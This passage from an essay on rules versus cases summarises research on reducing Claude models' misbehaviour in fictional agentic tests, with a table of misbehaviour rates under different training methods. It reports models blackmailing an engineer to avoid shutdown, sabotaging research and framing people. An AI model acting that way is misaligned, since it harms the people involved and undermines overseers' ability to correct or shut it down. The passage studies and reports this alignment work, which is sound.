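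If each ruling applied only to very similar cases, a mistaken one would do limited damage, just as some overfitting is harmless because the exceptions it creates are narrow. But the rulings would then give little guidance on new kinds of cases. Applying them more widely requires a way to tell which similarities matter, as with Yudkowsky's nearest neighbours. Judges' published reasons provide some of this information, which is missing from a bare list of outcomes like Delphi's training labels.

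### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on whether reasons help. Anthropic's researchers had found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly when working autonomously in fictional tests. The tests gave a model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime.

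Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. They suggest that in a situation unlike those conversations, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On this account, the model was extrapolating beyond its safety training data and relying on its prior from pretraining.

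To reduce misbehaviour, the researchers generated scenarios similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 records in which it behaved well. These records contained 30 million *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model processes. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing records by the preference model's score was even less effective, probably because its scores were a poor measure of behaviour in such situations.

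They then produced another set of answers to test-like scenarios with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to acknowledge uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The model still behaved well in every record, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on the best of these sets lowered misbehaviour to about 3%.

The third kind of training used conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma where they could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Training on three million tokens of this advice did as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases with reasons.

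| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Test-like cases, selected for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Separate audits, in which an automated system looked for many other kinds of misbehaviour, showed a larger difference. The model trained on advice did best in the audits' overall category. The researchers conclude that training on test-like cases reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in the audits. Developers who train on their own test can therefore miss a problem that remains. Released models showed a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in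 very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such cases. Those two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues also taught principles more directly, by training models on documents about the constitution written in the style of ordinary pretraining text. A large set of these documents, combined with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Many of the stories showed ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's thoughts and reasons, and none were about blackmail. The improvement from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

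A model could learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. Models that remembered the constitution better also behaved better in the blackmail test, which suggests they had done more than memorize it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

A Bayesian explanation like the one for insecure code suggests why giving reasons might help. "Refuse to blackmail people in stories about office email" and "do not coerce people" both predict every refusal in the test-like cases, but a refusal that gives coercion as its reason is much more likely under the second rule. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

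### Did the principles or the cases do the work?

The advice data's effect depended on both cases and principles. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 19%. The training examples were cases, but they were effective only after another copy of the model had carefully applied principles to them.

Most of the experiments also used different amounts of data. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 records from each set and got similar results, so the number of records does not explain the benefit of reasons. In another comparison, they presented the same material about Claude's values either as documents or as questions and answers. The documents taught the facts better and did slightly better on open-ended questions about values. But both formats stated the principles,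 so this comparison tested presentation.

To compare the methods directly, researchers would train one model only on verdicts, a second only on principles, and a third on a mixture, with the same amount of text and computing power for each. They would then test all three on dilemmas unlike any in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues did not run that experiment, but their impression from the ones they did run is that principles can be more effective than demonstrations alone, and that using both works best. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, so larger models or those from other companies might respond differently.
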